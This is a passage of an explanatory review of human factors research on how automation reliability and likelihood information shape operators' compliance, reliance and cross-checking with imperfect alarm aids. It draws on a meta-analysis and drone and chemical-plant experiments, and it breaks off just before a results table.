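# Automation reliability, likelihood information and how strongly operators adjust their dependence

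## What do reliability, likelihood information and dependence mean, and how are they measured?

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has long examined tasks that a person shares with an automated aid. The aid, such as a smoke detector or a cockpit icing alert, monitors a process or scans a scene and gives an alarm only when it detects a fault or a threat. Every such aid makes mistakes because its sensors are limited and its data are noisy, but the operator, the person who works with the aid, is usually responsible for the final decision. Many operators also have a second task. A pilot who hears an alert still has to fly the aircraft, and investigating the alert takes attention away from flying. The pilot must decide whether to act on the alert at once, investigate it first, or ignore it.

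An automated aid's reliability and likelihood information could both affect how strongly operators adjust their dependence on it. Reliability is how often the aid is in fact right. Likelihood information is anything that a designer, trainer or experimenter tells or shows the operator about how likely the aid is to be right. It excludes what operators learn for themselves by watching the aid succeed and fail, which is experience. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, concluded from two experiments that reliability influenced operators' behaviour more than likelihood information did. Schuler added that operators were more likely to adjust their behaviour when they perceived the aid as clearly good or clearly bad.

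Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "a good aid" and "adjusting" mean. Each term has more than one reasonable meaning, and experiments differ in which one they measure.

### Five measures from one table

Researchers usually describe an alarm system with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions that rest on ambiguous evidence. In every case a signal (a threat, a fault) is either present or absent, and the aid either gives an alarm or stays silent. That makes four possible outcomes. An alarm for a real signal is a hit, and an alarm for nothing is a false alarm. Silence during a real signal is a miss, and silence when nothing is there is a correct rejection. Schuler works through an example with 100 cases:

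| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five measures of reliability come out of these four numbers.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | share of real threats that set off an alarm | 32 / (32 + 8) | 0.80 |
| Correct rejection rate | share of threat-free cases that leave the aid silent | 36 / (36 + 24) | 0.60 |
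| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of alarms that are true | 32 / (32 + 24) | 0.57 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of silences that are right | 36 / (36 + 8) | 0.82 |
| Overall accuracy | share of all the aid's judgements that are right | (32 + 36) / 100 | 0.68 |

(The dissertation has 32 + 24 in the last sum, which is a slip; the printed answer of 0.68 requires 32 + 36.)

The first two measures divide by the column totals, while the two predictive values divide by the row totals. An operator can tell which row a case is in from whether the aid gives an alarm, but doesn't know the column. The PPV is therefore directly relevant to deciding how to respond to an alarm, and the NPV to deciding how to respond to silence. Overall accuracy is the average of the PPV and NPV, weighted by how often the aid gives an alarm (56% of the time here) and how often it stays silent (44%).

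Signal detection theory also separates how well an aid can tell signals from noise, its sensitivity or *d′*, from how readily it gives an alarm, its criterion or *c*. Both are calculated by converting the hit rate and the false alarm rate to *z* scores on the standard normal curve. For the aid in the table, the hit rate of 0.80 gives *z* = 0.84 and the false alarm rate of 0.40 gives *z* = −0.25. Sensitivity is the first score minus the second, 1.09, where zero would be no better than chance. The criterion is minus half their sum, −0.29, and a negative value means that the aid gives alarms readily. A designer who cannot improve the sensor can still move the criterion, but reducing misses this way increases false alarms, and vice versa.

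The predictive values depend on how common threats are, whereas sensitivity and criterion do not. Schuler built five versions of this aid with the same hit rate and correct rejection rate and varied only the base rate, the share of cases that contain a threat. With threats in 10% of cases, only 18% of alarms were true, while 96% of silences were right. With threats in 50% of cases, the PPV rose to 67% and the NPV fell to 75%. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 62% to 70%, so comparing the aids by accuracy alone would miss how much more likely an alarm was to be true in some versions than in others.

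### How a 95% detector gives mostly false alarms

The effect of the base rate is strongest when threats are rare, as they usually are outside the laboratory. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport security officer whose detector has a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95% each. One bag in a hundred contains a threat. When the detector gives an alarm, the officer wants to know how likely it is that the bag contains a threat.

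Bayes' rule turns the probability of an alarm given a threat into the probability of a threat given an alarm:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also gives an alarm for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495 bags. The officer therefore hears 590 alarms, of which 95 are true. About five in six alarms are false, even though the detector is accurate, because harmless bags far outnumber bags with threats.

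Du and colleagues add that, if one ignores the consequences of missing a threat, the officer need only check about 16 of every 100 alarms. That does not quite follow, because the officer cannot tell in advance which alarms are true. A PPV of 16% only lets the officer estimate how often a check will find something.

When the same detector stays silent, it is almost always right (9,405 of 9,410 times, an NPV above 99.9%). Its overall accuracy is 95%, whereas a detector that never gave an alarm would score 99%. Its silences deserve nearly complete confidence, but its alarms deserve little. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that rarer events lower the PPV and raise the NPV, so the two tend to diverge in the settings where alarms matter most. It therefore makes sense to assess alarms and silences separately.

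People rarely do the Bayesian calculation well. Du and colleagues give three reasons: the operator may not know the base rate, may know it but neglect it, or may confuse the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can estimate the predictive values fairly well from experience, but not the hit rate and false alarm rate.

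The form of likelihood information needs as much care as its accuracy, because operators make better use of some accurate descriptions of an aid than of others. One of the aids that Du and colleagues used in their experiment made 13 hits, 11 false alarms, 2 misses and 24 correct rejections in 50 trials. An experimenter could truthfully say that this aid is right 74% of the time, that 54% of its alarms and 92% of its silences are right, or that it catches 87% of threats and stays silent in 69% of harmless cases.

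### Following, rejecting and checking

Dependence means following the aid, either by acting when it gives an alarm (compliance) or by holding back when it is silent (reliance). For example, a plant operator who shuts a valve because a warning light comes on is complying, and one who leaves the gauges alone because no light has come on is relying. Many authors use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation.

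The distinction between compliance and reliance goes back to an experiment in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students sorted items in a task that resembled controlling a production process, with a binary warning indicator to help them. The conditions differed in how valid the warning was and how close it appeared to the item being judged. Students partly adjusted their responses to the warning's validity, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer took the results to suggest that trust in warnings might have these two dimensions. Meyer (2004), *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, then described compliance and reliance as two forms of response to a warning system and classified the factors that determine them.

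On this view, false alarms, which lower the PPV, should mainly reduce compliance, and misses, which lower the NPV, should mainly reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments that support this separation, but also others in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined the effect of error types again, using a simulated drone task. Even if the same false alarms affect both compliance and reliance, researchers can still define and count them separately because they are responses to different events.

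An operator who has access to the underlying evidence can follow the aid, ignore it, or cross-check, which means looking at the evidence before deciding. Manzey and colleagues describe this decision in two stages. In the first, the operator follows the alarm if it seems dependable enough and dismisses it if it seems poor enough. If it falls in between, the operator goes on to the second, more laborious stage and cross-checks. Cross-checking removes uncertainty but takes time from other work.

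Researchers call a response blind when the operator makes it without looking. With cross-checking available, Schuler sorts every response into one of three kinds, separately for alarms and silences:

| | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind following | reports a threat without looking (blind compliance) | reports nothing and does not look (blind reliance) |
| Blind rejection | reports nothing and does not look | reports a threat without looking |
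| Cross-checking | looks at the evidence | looks at the evidence |

Each column adds up to 100%, so when one share falls, another must rise. Suppose blind compliance drops from 60% to 40% after a run of false alarms. If cross-checking rises by those 20 points, the operator will still find the real threats but take longer. If blind rejection rises instead, the operator will miss some real threats. Researchers call this second pattern the cry-wolf effect. If a study reports only the compliance rate, readers can't tell which of the two occurred.

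Studies that never recorded whether operators cross-checked can report only agreement, meaning how often the operator's final response matched the aid's. An operator who cross-checks every case in the 100-case table and always sees the truth would agree with 57% of the alarms and 82% of the silences without depending on the aid at all. With a better aid, the same operator would agree more often simply because the aid is right more often. Schuler warns about this problem, which is a reason to give agreement rates less weight than blind compliance and blind reliance.

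### Trust and dependence

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the aid, which is different from measuring dependence. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the field builds on, defined trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Dependence is a behaviour, and trust influences it. Lee and See held that trust guides the use of automation when a situation is too complex or unexpected for the operator to understand the system fully. But workload and the effort of checking can also change dependence while trust stays the same.

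In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so people who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Trust is easy to measure, but researchers should not use it as a substitute for measuring dependence, according to 2021 slides from the National Academies.

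In Schuler's data, for example, blind reliance rose over 100 trials while average trust ratings showed no significant change. Schuler offers two explanations that would make this less striking. Individual rises and falls in trust may have cancelled out in the average, and participants had to give a single rating for both the aid's alarms and its silences, which differed in quality. Even so, a researcher with only the trust ratings would have missed the rise in blind reliance.

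### The Michigan drone task

Several of the experiments that bear on Schuler's claim use the same simulation, developed at the University of Michigan. Du and colleagues describe it most fully. The participants, university students, play the operator of a group of surveillance drones and do two tasks at once in 10-second trials.

In the first task, tracking, the participant uses a joystick to keep a green circle on a crosshair in the centre of the screen. The circle drifts as if it were being pushed around on a slippery surface. The program records the distance between the circle and the crosshair 20 times a second and converts the typical error over the trial into a score from 0 to 10.

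The second job is threat detection. Each trial shows four still photographs, and a threat, if there is one, is a person in one of them. There are no decoys. At the start of the trial, the aid either gives an alarm, with a spoken "Danger" and a red alert on the tracking display, or stays silent. The participant presses a button to report a threat and does nothing if there is none. A correct report earns 5 points minus half a point for each second it took, so a report after two seconds earns 4. Correctly not pressing the button earns 5 points, and a wrong answer earns 0.

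Participants can see only one display at a time, so they have to leave the tracking task to look at the photographs. Each switch takes half a second, so looking and returning takes at least one of the ten seconds, and the circle drifts during that time. The photographs always show the truth, so participants who look carefully don't have to guess. After each trial, participants see whether their detection answer was right, their points for both tasks and their running total.

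Du and colleagues ran a pilot study to set the points so that participants would gain roughly as much by looking at the photographs as they lost in tracking, but the two did not balance in later use. Schuler found that participants earned 3.97 fewer tracking points on average in trials with a cross-check than in trials without one, a large loss when detection is worth at most 5. This difference may somewhat overstate the loss caused by cross-checking, since weaker trackers may also have looked more often. However, some of Du and colleagues' participants said that tracking was boring and that they preferred to look at the photographs even when this was not the best strategy, so a cross-check in this task is not always a sign of doubt about the aid.

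The feedback matters more for the comparison between reliability and information, because participants who receive no likelihood information can still learn from it, trial by trial, how often the alarms are true. This is harder in many real jobs, where an operator who ignores an alarm may not find out for a long time, if ever, whether it was true. The drone task therefore gives participants an unusually good chance to learn from experience what they would otherwise need likelihood information to know.

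Du and colleagues gave each participant two blocks of 50 trials, one with an aid that was right 74% of the time and one with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In Schuler's own experiments, each participant worked with a single aid for 100 trials, which Schuler divided into quarters of 25.

### Two senses of "adjusting strongly"

Saying that operators adjust strongly to an aid can mean two things, and neither implies the other. Their behavior may differ greatly between conditions, as when people with a good aid behave very differently from people with a bad one, or when the same people behave differently in different blocks. Or their behavior may change greatly with experience, so that one group behaves differently at the end of a session than at the start.

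Schuler's two studies of likelihood information happen to show each one nearly on its own. The first reanalysed Du and colleagues' data. Among participants who knew the aid's overall accuracy, blind compliance differed greatly between the two aids but changed little with experience. It was 31% with the poorer aid and 59% with the better one in the first 25 trials, and 30% and 53% in the next 25. In the second study, everyone worked with the same aid, which had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. Blind compliance rose greatly with experience, and likelihood information hardly affected it. It went from 33% in the first quarter to 55% in the last among people who had received no likelihood information, and from 30% to 57% among people who knew the predictive values.

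Confusing the two senses of adjustment can reverse a finding. If accurate likelihood information leads an operator to treat the aid correctly from the first trial, that operator will show no change with experience, and a researcher who measures adjustment as change will conclude that the information suppressed it. An operator who starts out badly wrong and slowly recovers will appear to adjust better. Change over a session can also have causes that have little to do with the aid. For instance, people get better at tracking with practice, which may alter how much they lose by looking away. Averaging over a whole session, however, hides change. The uninformed group averaged about 45% blind compliance, but its rate rose by 22 points over the session.

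Schuler's claim involves both senses. The first part, that reliability matters more than information, is about differences between conditions. The second part, that people adjust more to clearly good or clearly bad aids, reads most naturally as a claim about change with experience, and Schuler had predicted in an earlier chapter that people would adapt faster to the most and least reliable aids. But the most obvious evidence for the second part, high compliance with good alarms and low compliance with bad ones, is a difference between conditions. It would look the same if everyone had settled on a way of working within the first few trials and never changed it.

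## How closely does dependence follow the aid's actual reliability?

Operators nearly always depend more on a more reliable aid. The size of the increase is harder to determine, because each experiment has its own task and most compare only two or three levels of reliability. Schuler therefore pooled the published experiments in a meta-analysis to estimate how much dependence rises with each point of reliability.

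### The average slope across 22 studies

Schuler searched six digital libraries for work published between January 1996 and June 2021. The search returned 20,485 different records, which Schuler and a colleague screened independently. To qualify, a study had to be an experiment in which people did at least two tasks at once, with the help of an imperfect aid that gave yes-or-no diagnoses. It also had to report enough to calculate the aid's reliability and at least one measure of dependence. Nineteen studies qualified, and their reference lists led to three more.

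Schuler then fitted straight lines to the results, allowing for the likeness between data points from the same article:

| Response | Predictor | Articles | Data points | Average rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | PPV | 12 | 93 | 44% | 0.74 |
| Cross-checking of alarms | PPV | 3 | 21 | 59% | −0.52 |
| Blind reliance | NPV | 9 | 82 | 60% | 0.89 |
| Cross-checking of silences | NPV | 2 | 20 | 35% | −0.90 |

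A slope of 0.74 means that blind compliance is 7.4 percentage points higher on average for every additional 10 points of PPV. If one aid's alarms are true half the time and another's 90% of the time, the line predicts about 30 points more blind compliance with the second aid. With a slope of 1, compliance would be one point higher for each additional point of PPV.

The slope for reliance looks steeper than the slope for compliance, but it is much less certain. Schuler's test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for compliance and 0.4 to 1.4 for reliance, and the two slopes did not differ significantly.

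The slopes also suggest what operators do when they stop following the aid. Since the shares of the three possible responses add up to 100%, their slopes must add up to zero. After an alarm, a 10-point fall in PPV lowers blind compliance by 7.4 points and raises cross-checking by 5.2 points, so blind rejection should rise by about 2 points. After silence, the slopes for blindly following the aid and for cross-checking cancel almost exactly. Operators who lose confidence in silences apparently start to check them, and hardly ever report a threat without looking. This arithmetic is approximate because the slopes come from different sets of studies.

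Overall accuracy predicted behaviour less strongly. Its slope for blind dependence was 0.57, and it did not predict cross-checking, although only two articles had the data to test this.

The main weakness of the meta-analysis is that few studies measured checking. Schuler also treated differences in workload, age and expectations as noise, and used averages over whole sessions, so the slopes describe only differences between conditions.

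### Is there a threshold at 70%?

Schuler's lines for blind following and cross-checking intersect at a PPV of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silences. Above those values, people mostly followed the aid blindly, and below them they mostly checked. These crossing points are rough. For alarms, one line comes from twelve articles and the other from three, so the comparison is largely between different people doing different tasks. If participants in those three studies checked 10 percentage points more often than operators generally do, the true crossing point would be about 8 percentage points lower.

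Schuler noticed that 70% was close to an older and better-known figure from Wickens and Dixon (2007). *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* compared how well people performed with an imperfect aid and without one. Across 35 data points from 20 studies, the aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in its benefit. The benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 0.70, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

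Schuler inferred from the match between the two figures that operators check appropriately, following an aid when it is worth having and checking it when it is not. That reading is generous, because the figures measure different things and their match may be a coincidence. Wickens and Dixon's 0.70 is an overall accuracy, whereas Schuler's 70% is a PPV, and an aid can easily be above 70% on one measure and below it on the other.

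The older figure is also less precise than it looks. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis more strictly with 12 studies. They estimated the break-even point at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. They could not establish a similar cutoff for PPV.

Rein and colleagues wanted the accuracy threshold in order to judge Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger of conflict, and the program correctly gives no warning about them. The program's accuracy was above the threshold's confidence interval when Rein and colleagues included a large set of these correct rejections, and below it when they left correct rejections out. A threshold in overall accuracy is hard to apply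 without a way to decide how many uneventful cases to count.

Other experiments suggest that an aid's drawbacks appear gradually, and partly in the operator's other work. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave four groups alarm systems that tended to miss faults, with reliabilities from 68.75% to 93.75%. All four groups did better than a group with no alarms. But the group with the least reliable system had to devote more attention to monitoring, and its relative performance on another task declined.

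According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, operators may also keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. The figure of 0.70 is best treated as a reminder that an aid can do harm while its reliability is still well above chance.

### All or nothing

A straight line through group averages does not show how any one operator behaves. An average compliance rate of 50% could come from a group where every operator follows half the alarms, or from one where half the operators follow every alarm and the rest follow none.

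Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals as well as averages, in four experiments with 256 students. The students worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a quality check, where an alarm system showed a red light (an alarm) if it judged the product faulty and a green light (the equivalent of silence) if not. Meanwhile the students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a correct rejection rate of 60%, and Manzey and colleagues changed only how many containers were faulty. The last column follows from the other figures:

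| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 61% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 64% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | 76% |

Overall accuracy varies much less than the PPV, as it did with the five aids Schuler built. A rule that accepted any aid with an overall accuracy above 70% would accept the last one, which is wrong more often than right when it is silent, and reject the first, which is almost always right when it is silent.

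Each student worked with one of the five systems. They first had 100 training trials with feedback, and then saw the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The experiments therefore show how people respond to reliability they know from both experience and likelihood information.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the containers. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to comply with every alarm if the PPV was above 50% and with none if it was below. The experimenters had expected many students to use probability matching, which means following the aid about as often as it is right. Matching earns fewer points. With a PPV of 70%, a student who complies with every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who complies with a random 70% of alarms is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

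On average, compliance looked a lot like probability matching. By the second block, students complied with about 16% of alarms when 10% of alarms were true (a PPV of 10%), and with almost all of them when the PPV was 70% or 90%. But 35 of the 56 students gave the same response to at least 90% of alarms. At the two highest PPVs, 16 of 21 students complied with nearly all alarms. At the three lowest, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all alarms, three complied with nearly all, and the other 16 mixed their responses. Even the students who mixed their responses mostly complied more often than probability matching would predict. When half the alarms were true, for example, they complied with 66%.

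Much of the apparent slope therefore came from more people following the aid, and only part of it from each person following it a little more. Compliance jumped between PPVs of 50% and 70% but barely changed between 70% and 90%, because nearly everyone was already complying at 70%.

### What changes when operators can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could also inspect a container. An inspection always revealed the truth, but it took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

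Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most when the PPV was 50%, where an alarm is least informative about the container, and to check little at 10% or 90%, where it is fairly clear what to do. Their prediction held only in the upper half of the range. Students checked less often at 90% than at lower PPVs, although even there only four or five of the 16 complied with at least 90% of alarms without checking. Checking was the most common response at PPVs from 10% to 70%, and its frequency did not differ significantly across that range. No student in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored 90% of the alarms.

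The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, and students did better when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10% but only 82% when it was 70%, because they checked the less reliable alarms and accepted the more reliable ones without checking.

In exchange for this accuracy, students in the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less completed fewer orders in the other task, about 61 per block compared with 75 in the first experiment. The payoffs allow a rough estimate of whether this was worthwhile. A check turns a possible loss of two points into a gain of two, so it is worth four points multiplied by the chance of otherwise being wrong. With a PPV of 10%, a student who ignores an alarm has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the check is worth 0.4 points. Eight seconds of ordering was worth a little over one point at the pace of the first experiment.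 By this estimate, checking gained points when the PPV was 50%, roughly broke even at 30% and 70%, and lost points at 10% and 90%. If students aimed to earn points, they checked far too many of the least reliable alarms.

Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms at a PPV of 10% carries the same risk of error as complying at 90%. Students accepted the risk of acting on a false alarm much more readily than the risk of missing a fault, even though they lost two points for either mistake. The chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem worse. The experimenters also consider a more general bias, in which people would rather be wrong by following an aid than by ignoring it.

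Making checks harder had little effect in the third experiment (60 students). A check took about 14 seconds, and students in all five groups checked somewhat less, but the pattern stayed the same. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment (another 60 students) had a larger effect. Most students whose alarms had a PPV of 70% now complied without checking, and students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% ignored most of them. Three of the 12 students in the 10% group ignored more than 90%, so the cry-wolf effect had partly returned. Checking remained the main response at PPVs of 30% and 50%.

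At the same PPV, operators can thus ignore an alert, check it or comply with it, depending on whether a check is possible and how busy they are. This is a good reason to distrust predictions for a particular workplace that rely on any single slope, including Schuler's 0.74.

### Why a few misses matter so much

Operators seem especially sensitive to alarms that fail to sound when they should. Gérard and Manzey (2010), in *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, used a similar chemical plant task and the same range of predictive values. Schuler reports that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped 20 points, from 90% to 70%, and that blind reliance fell by the same amount when the NPV dropped only 5 points, from 98% to 93%.

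Part of the difference comes from counting how often the aid is right rather than how often it is wrong. If the PPV falls from 90% to 70%, the share of alarms that are wrong triples, from 10% to 30%. If the NPV falls from 98% to 93%, the share of silences that are wrong grows by a factor of three and a half, from 2% to 7%. An operator who pays attention to errors would see two changes of similar size.

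Proportions cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked practically no green lights when the NPV was 98% and about 40% of them when it was 93%. Lowering the NPV to 86% doubled the share of wrong silences but made no significant difference to checking. Whether the operator can treat silence as practically certain seems to matter most. In a block of 100 containers, the system with an NPV of 98% missed one fault, which is easy to dismiss, while the system with an NPV of 93% missed three or four.

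Gérard and Manzey's explanation was that people try to avoid errors of omission, meaning failures to act when they should. This fits the students' reluctance to ignore even very poor alarms. It also fits the finding that the drop from 98% to 93% had no visible effect in the first experiment, where nobody could check. A student who doubted a green light in that experiment could only declare the container faulty, which would have been wrong 93% of the time. When a check was available, a student with the same doubt could sensibly use it instead.

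Manzey and colleagues lowered the NPV by making faults more common, which also raised the PPV from 10% to 30%. The higher PPV is unlikely to have caused the loss of reliance, since better alarms should if anything make operators more confident in the system. But time pressure clearly mattered, so operators are this sensitive to misses when they have time to act on them. With the third task added, the same fall in NPV raised the checking of green lights only to about 9%.

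### Do false alarms damage reliance as well?

If compliance and reliance are separate, as Meyer proposed, false alarms should leave reliance largely intact. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had people fly a simulated drone while an aid watched the system gauges for failures. For some people the aid gave false alarms and for others it missed failures, with a reliability of 67% in both cases. Schuler describes the effects of the two kinds of error as relatively independent. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, report that in the same data misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms apparently reduced both reliance and compliance. They add that the experiment was too insensitive to be conclusive.

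They therefore ran a stronger test with 32 students, who kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were right in 60% of 80 trials but made opposite errors:

| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
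| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the other aid took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they looked at the gauge first.

False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. The average error was 243 with the aid that gave false alarms and 182 with the aid that missed failures (not a significant difference), compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. Their poor tracking suggests that they watched the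 gauge anyway.

The students may instead have looked at the gauge in advance more to prepare for an alarm than because they distrusted the silence. The aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student waiting at the start of a trial could be fairly sure that one was coming and that it might well be false. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the students responded more slowly to alarms. But the students may have been slow simply because they looked at the gauge again after each alarm, so the experiment doesn't rule the explanation out.

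The results for these two aids are also relevant to the 0.70 threshold, because both aids were below it. Students with the aid that gave false alarms detected failures significantly worse than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Aids that make the same number of errors can evidently do different amounts of harm, though false alarms are not always more harmful than misses. In a second experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, as Schuler summarises it, student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one whose errors were evenly divided between the two.

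Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) removed some of these difficulties in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red or green cue appeared before every image, and feedback followed every decision, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. The experimenters varied one predictive value between 75% and 95% and held the other at 90%. They measured compliance and reliance by how far a red or green cue shifted a student's readiness to report the digit, compared with blocks without cues.

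The share of green cues that were right (NPV) had no effect on compliance, but the share of red cues that were right (PPV) did affect reliance. Students used the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but gave them no weight when only 75% were, even though 90% of green cues were right in both groups. The detector's higher overall accuracy probably does not explain this difference. Accuracy rose from about 81% to 93% when the PPV improved, but it rose by the same amount when the NPV improved, and compliance did not change.

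These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of the asymmetry, that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms than to silences, or that they may fear misses so much that any sign that the system is poor makes them unwilling to rely on it.

Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people rely less on green lights. In their first experiment, students accepted practically every green light when the negative predictive value (NPV) was 98%, even though nine out of ten alarms were false. This may be partly because they had seen a table that listed misses and false alarms separately. The experimenters caution that they had not designed the study to detect such cross-effects, and the positive predictive value (PPV) and NPV always changed together.

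The evidence is more consistent about misses than about false alarms. None of these three research groups found that misses reduce compliance. False alarms reduced reliance in two of the three sets of experiments, and it is still unclear why the results differed.

### Do professionals respond in the same way?

Almost all of this evidence comes from students, who have no training in the job they are simulating and nothing serious to lose. In a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes in a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, such as tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative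 or when the system prompted them. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

The difference in reliability had no significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough when they had so much else to do.

This study is weak evidence against the meta-analysis, whose slope of 0.57 for overall accuracy would predict about 11 points more dependence for a 20-point improvement. The study had only 17 participants, five minutes is a short time to notice a difference, and a non-significant result does not show that the effect was zero. The automation was also of a different kind, since it carried out tasks instead of judging whether a threat was present, and "reliance" in the report means how long it was switched on.

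The result resembles one part of the student data. When Manzey and colleagues' students could not check, they also behaved almost identically with PPVs of 70% and 90%, and the large change came between 50% and 70%. A study that compares only 70% with 90% may miss the range in which people change how much they depend on the aid. Ranes and colleagues recommend testing a wider range, which would need to include clearly bad automation to show whether professionals are less sensitive to reliability than students.

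The two groups' results were more alike for workload. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they rated their workload as high, and the students complied with more of the 70% alarms without checking once they had a third task. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation.

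## Which kinds of likelihood information change what operators do?

The students in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant knew exactly how often their alarm system had been right. Operators outside the laboratory rarely know this, and telling them costs much less than building a better detector. Researchers have therefore proposed likelihood information as a remedy for misplaced dependence, but experiments have given mixed results.

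In some experiments, participants used automation better when they knew how reliable it was. Du and colleagues cite one by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in which participants worked with four drones that classified targets as friendly or hostile. Participants who knew the drones' overall accuracy chose a more suitable strategy and performed better. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. Its "friend" labels were always correct, but someone labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or a neutral. According to Schuler, participants who knew the aid's PPV depended on it more appropriately than those who did not.

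Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley (2017) asked people to find targets among simulated sonar returns and drew rings on the display to show how likely a target was. The rings affected how readily people reported a target and where they directed their attention, but did not improve their ability to tell targets from noise.

### Granularity and directness

Du and colleagues noticed that these experiments had disclosed different figures, and suggested that a figure's granularity and directness determine whether it helps. Granularity is how specific the figure is to particular conditions. Overall accuracy is coarse because it is a single number for alarms and silences together. Directness is how far an operator can act on the figure without estimating something else or combining it with other information.

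They compared three formats, using the two aids described earlier:

| Format | Aid with 74% accuracy | Aid with 90% accuracy | Granularity | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% | Low | Fairly high: usable as a general guide |
| Predictive values | PPV 54%, NPV 92% | PPV 78%, NPV 97% | High | High: usable at once |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | High | Low: requires the base rate and Bayes' rule |

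Hit and correct rejection rates give an aid's accuracy separately for trials with and without a threat, but the operator cannot see which kind of trial it is. A participant who knows that the poorer aid has rates of 87% and 69% still has to work out how likely it is to be right when it stays silent. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, so in 100 trials the aid would stay silent in about 4 of the 30 with a threat and 48 of the 70 without one. About 92% of its silences would therefore be right.

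But the participants did not know the base rate. Half of their eight practice trials had contained a threat, although the experimenters had explained that the detector in those trials was only an illustration. Someone who wrongly assumed the same base rate in the experiment would still calculate an NPV of 84% and could conclude that the silences were fairly dependable. However, few people are likely to do this calculation while steering with a joystick.

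Du and colleagues predicted that predictive values would help most, and hit and correct rejection rates least.

### The three formats compared

Sixty students provided usable data, 20 for each format. The experimenters balanced the order of the two aids, explained what the figures meant and had each student calculate them for a made-up example until they got the answer right. The figures stayed on the screen throughout the experiment. If students had difficulty with hit rates, it was therefore probably not because they had never learned the definition.

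The averages for each group were:

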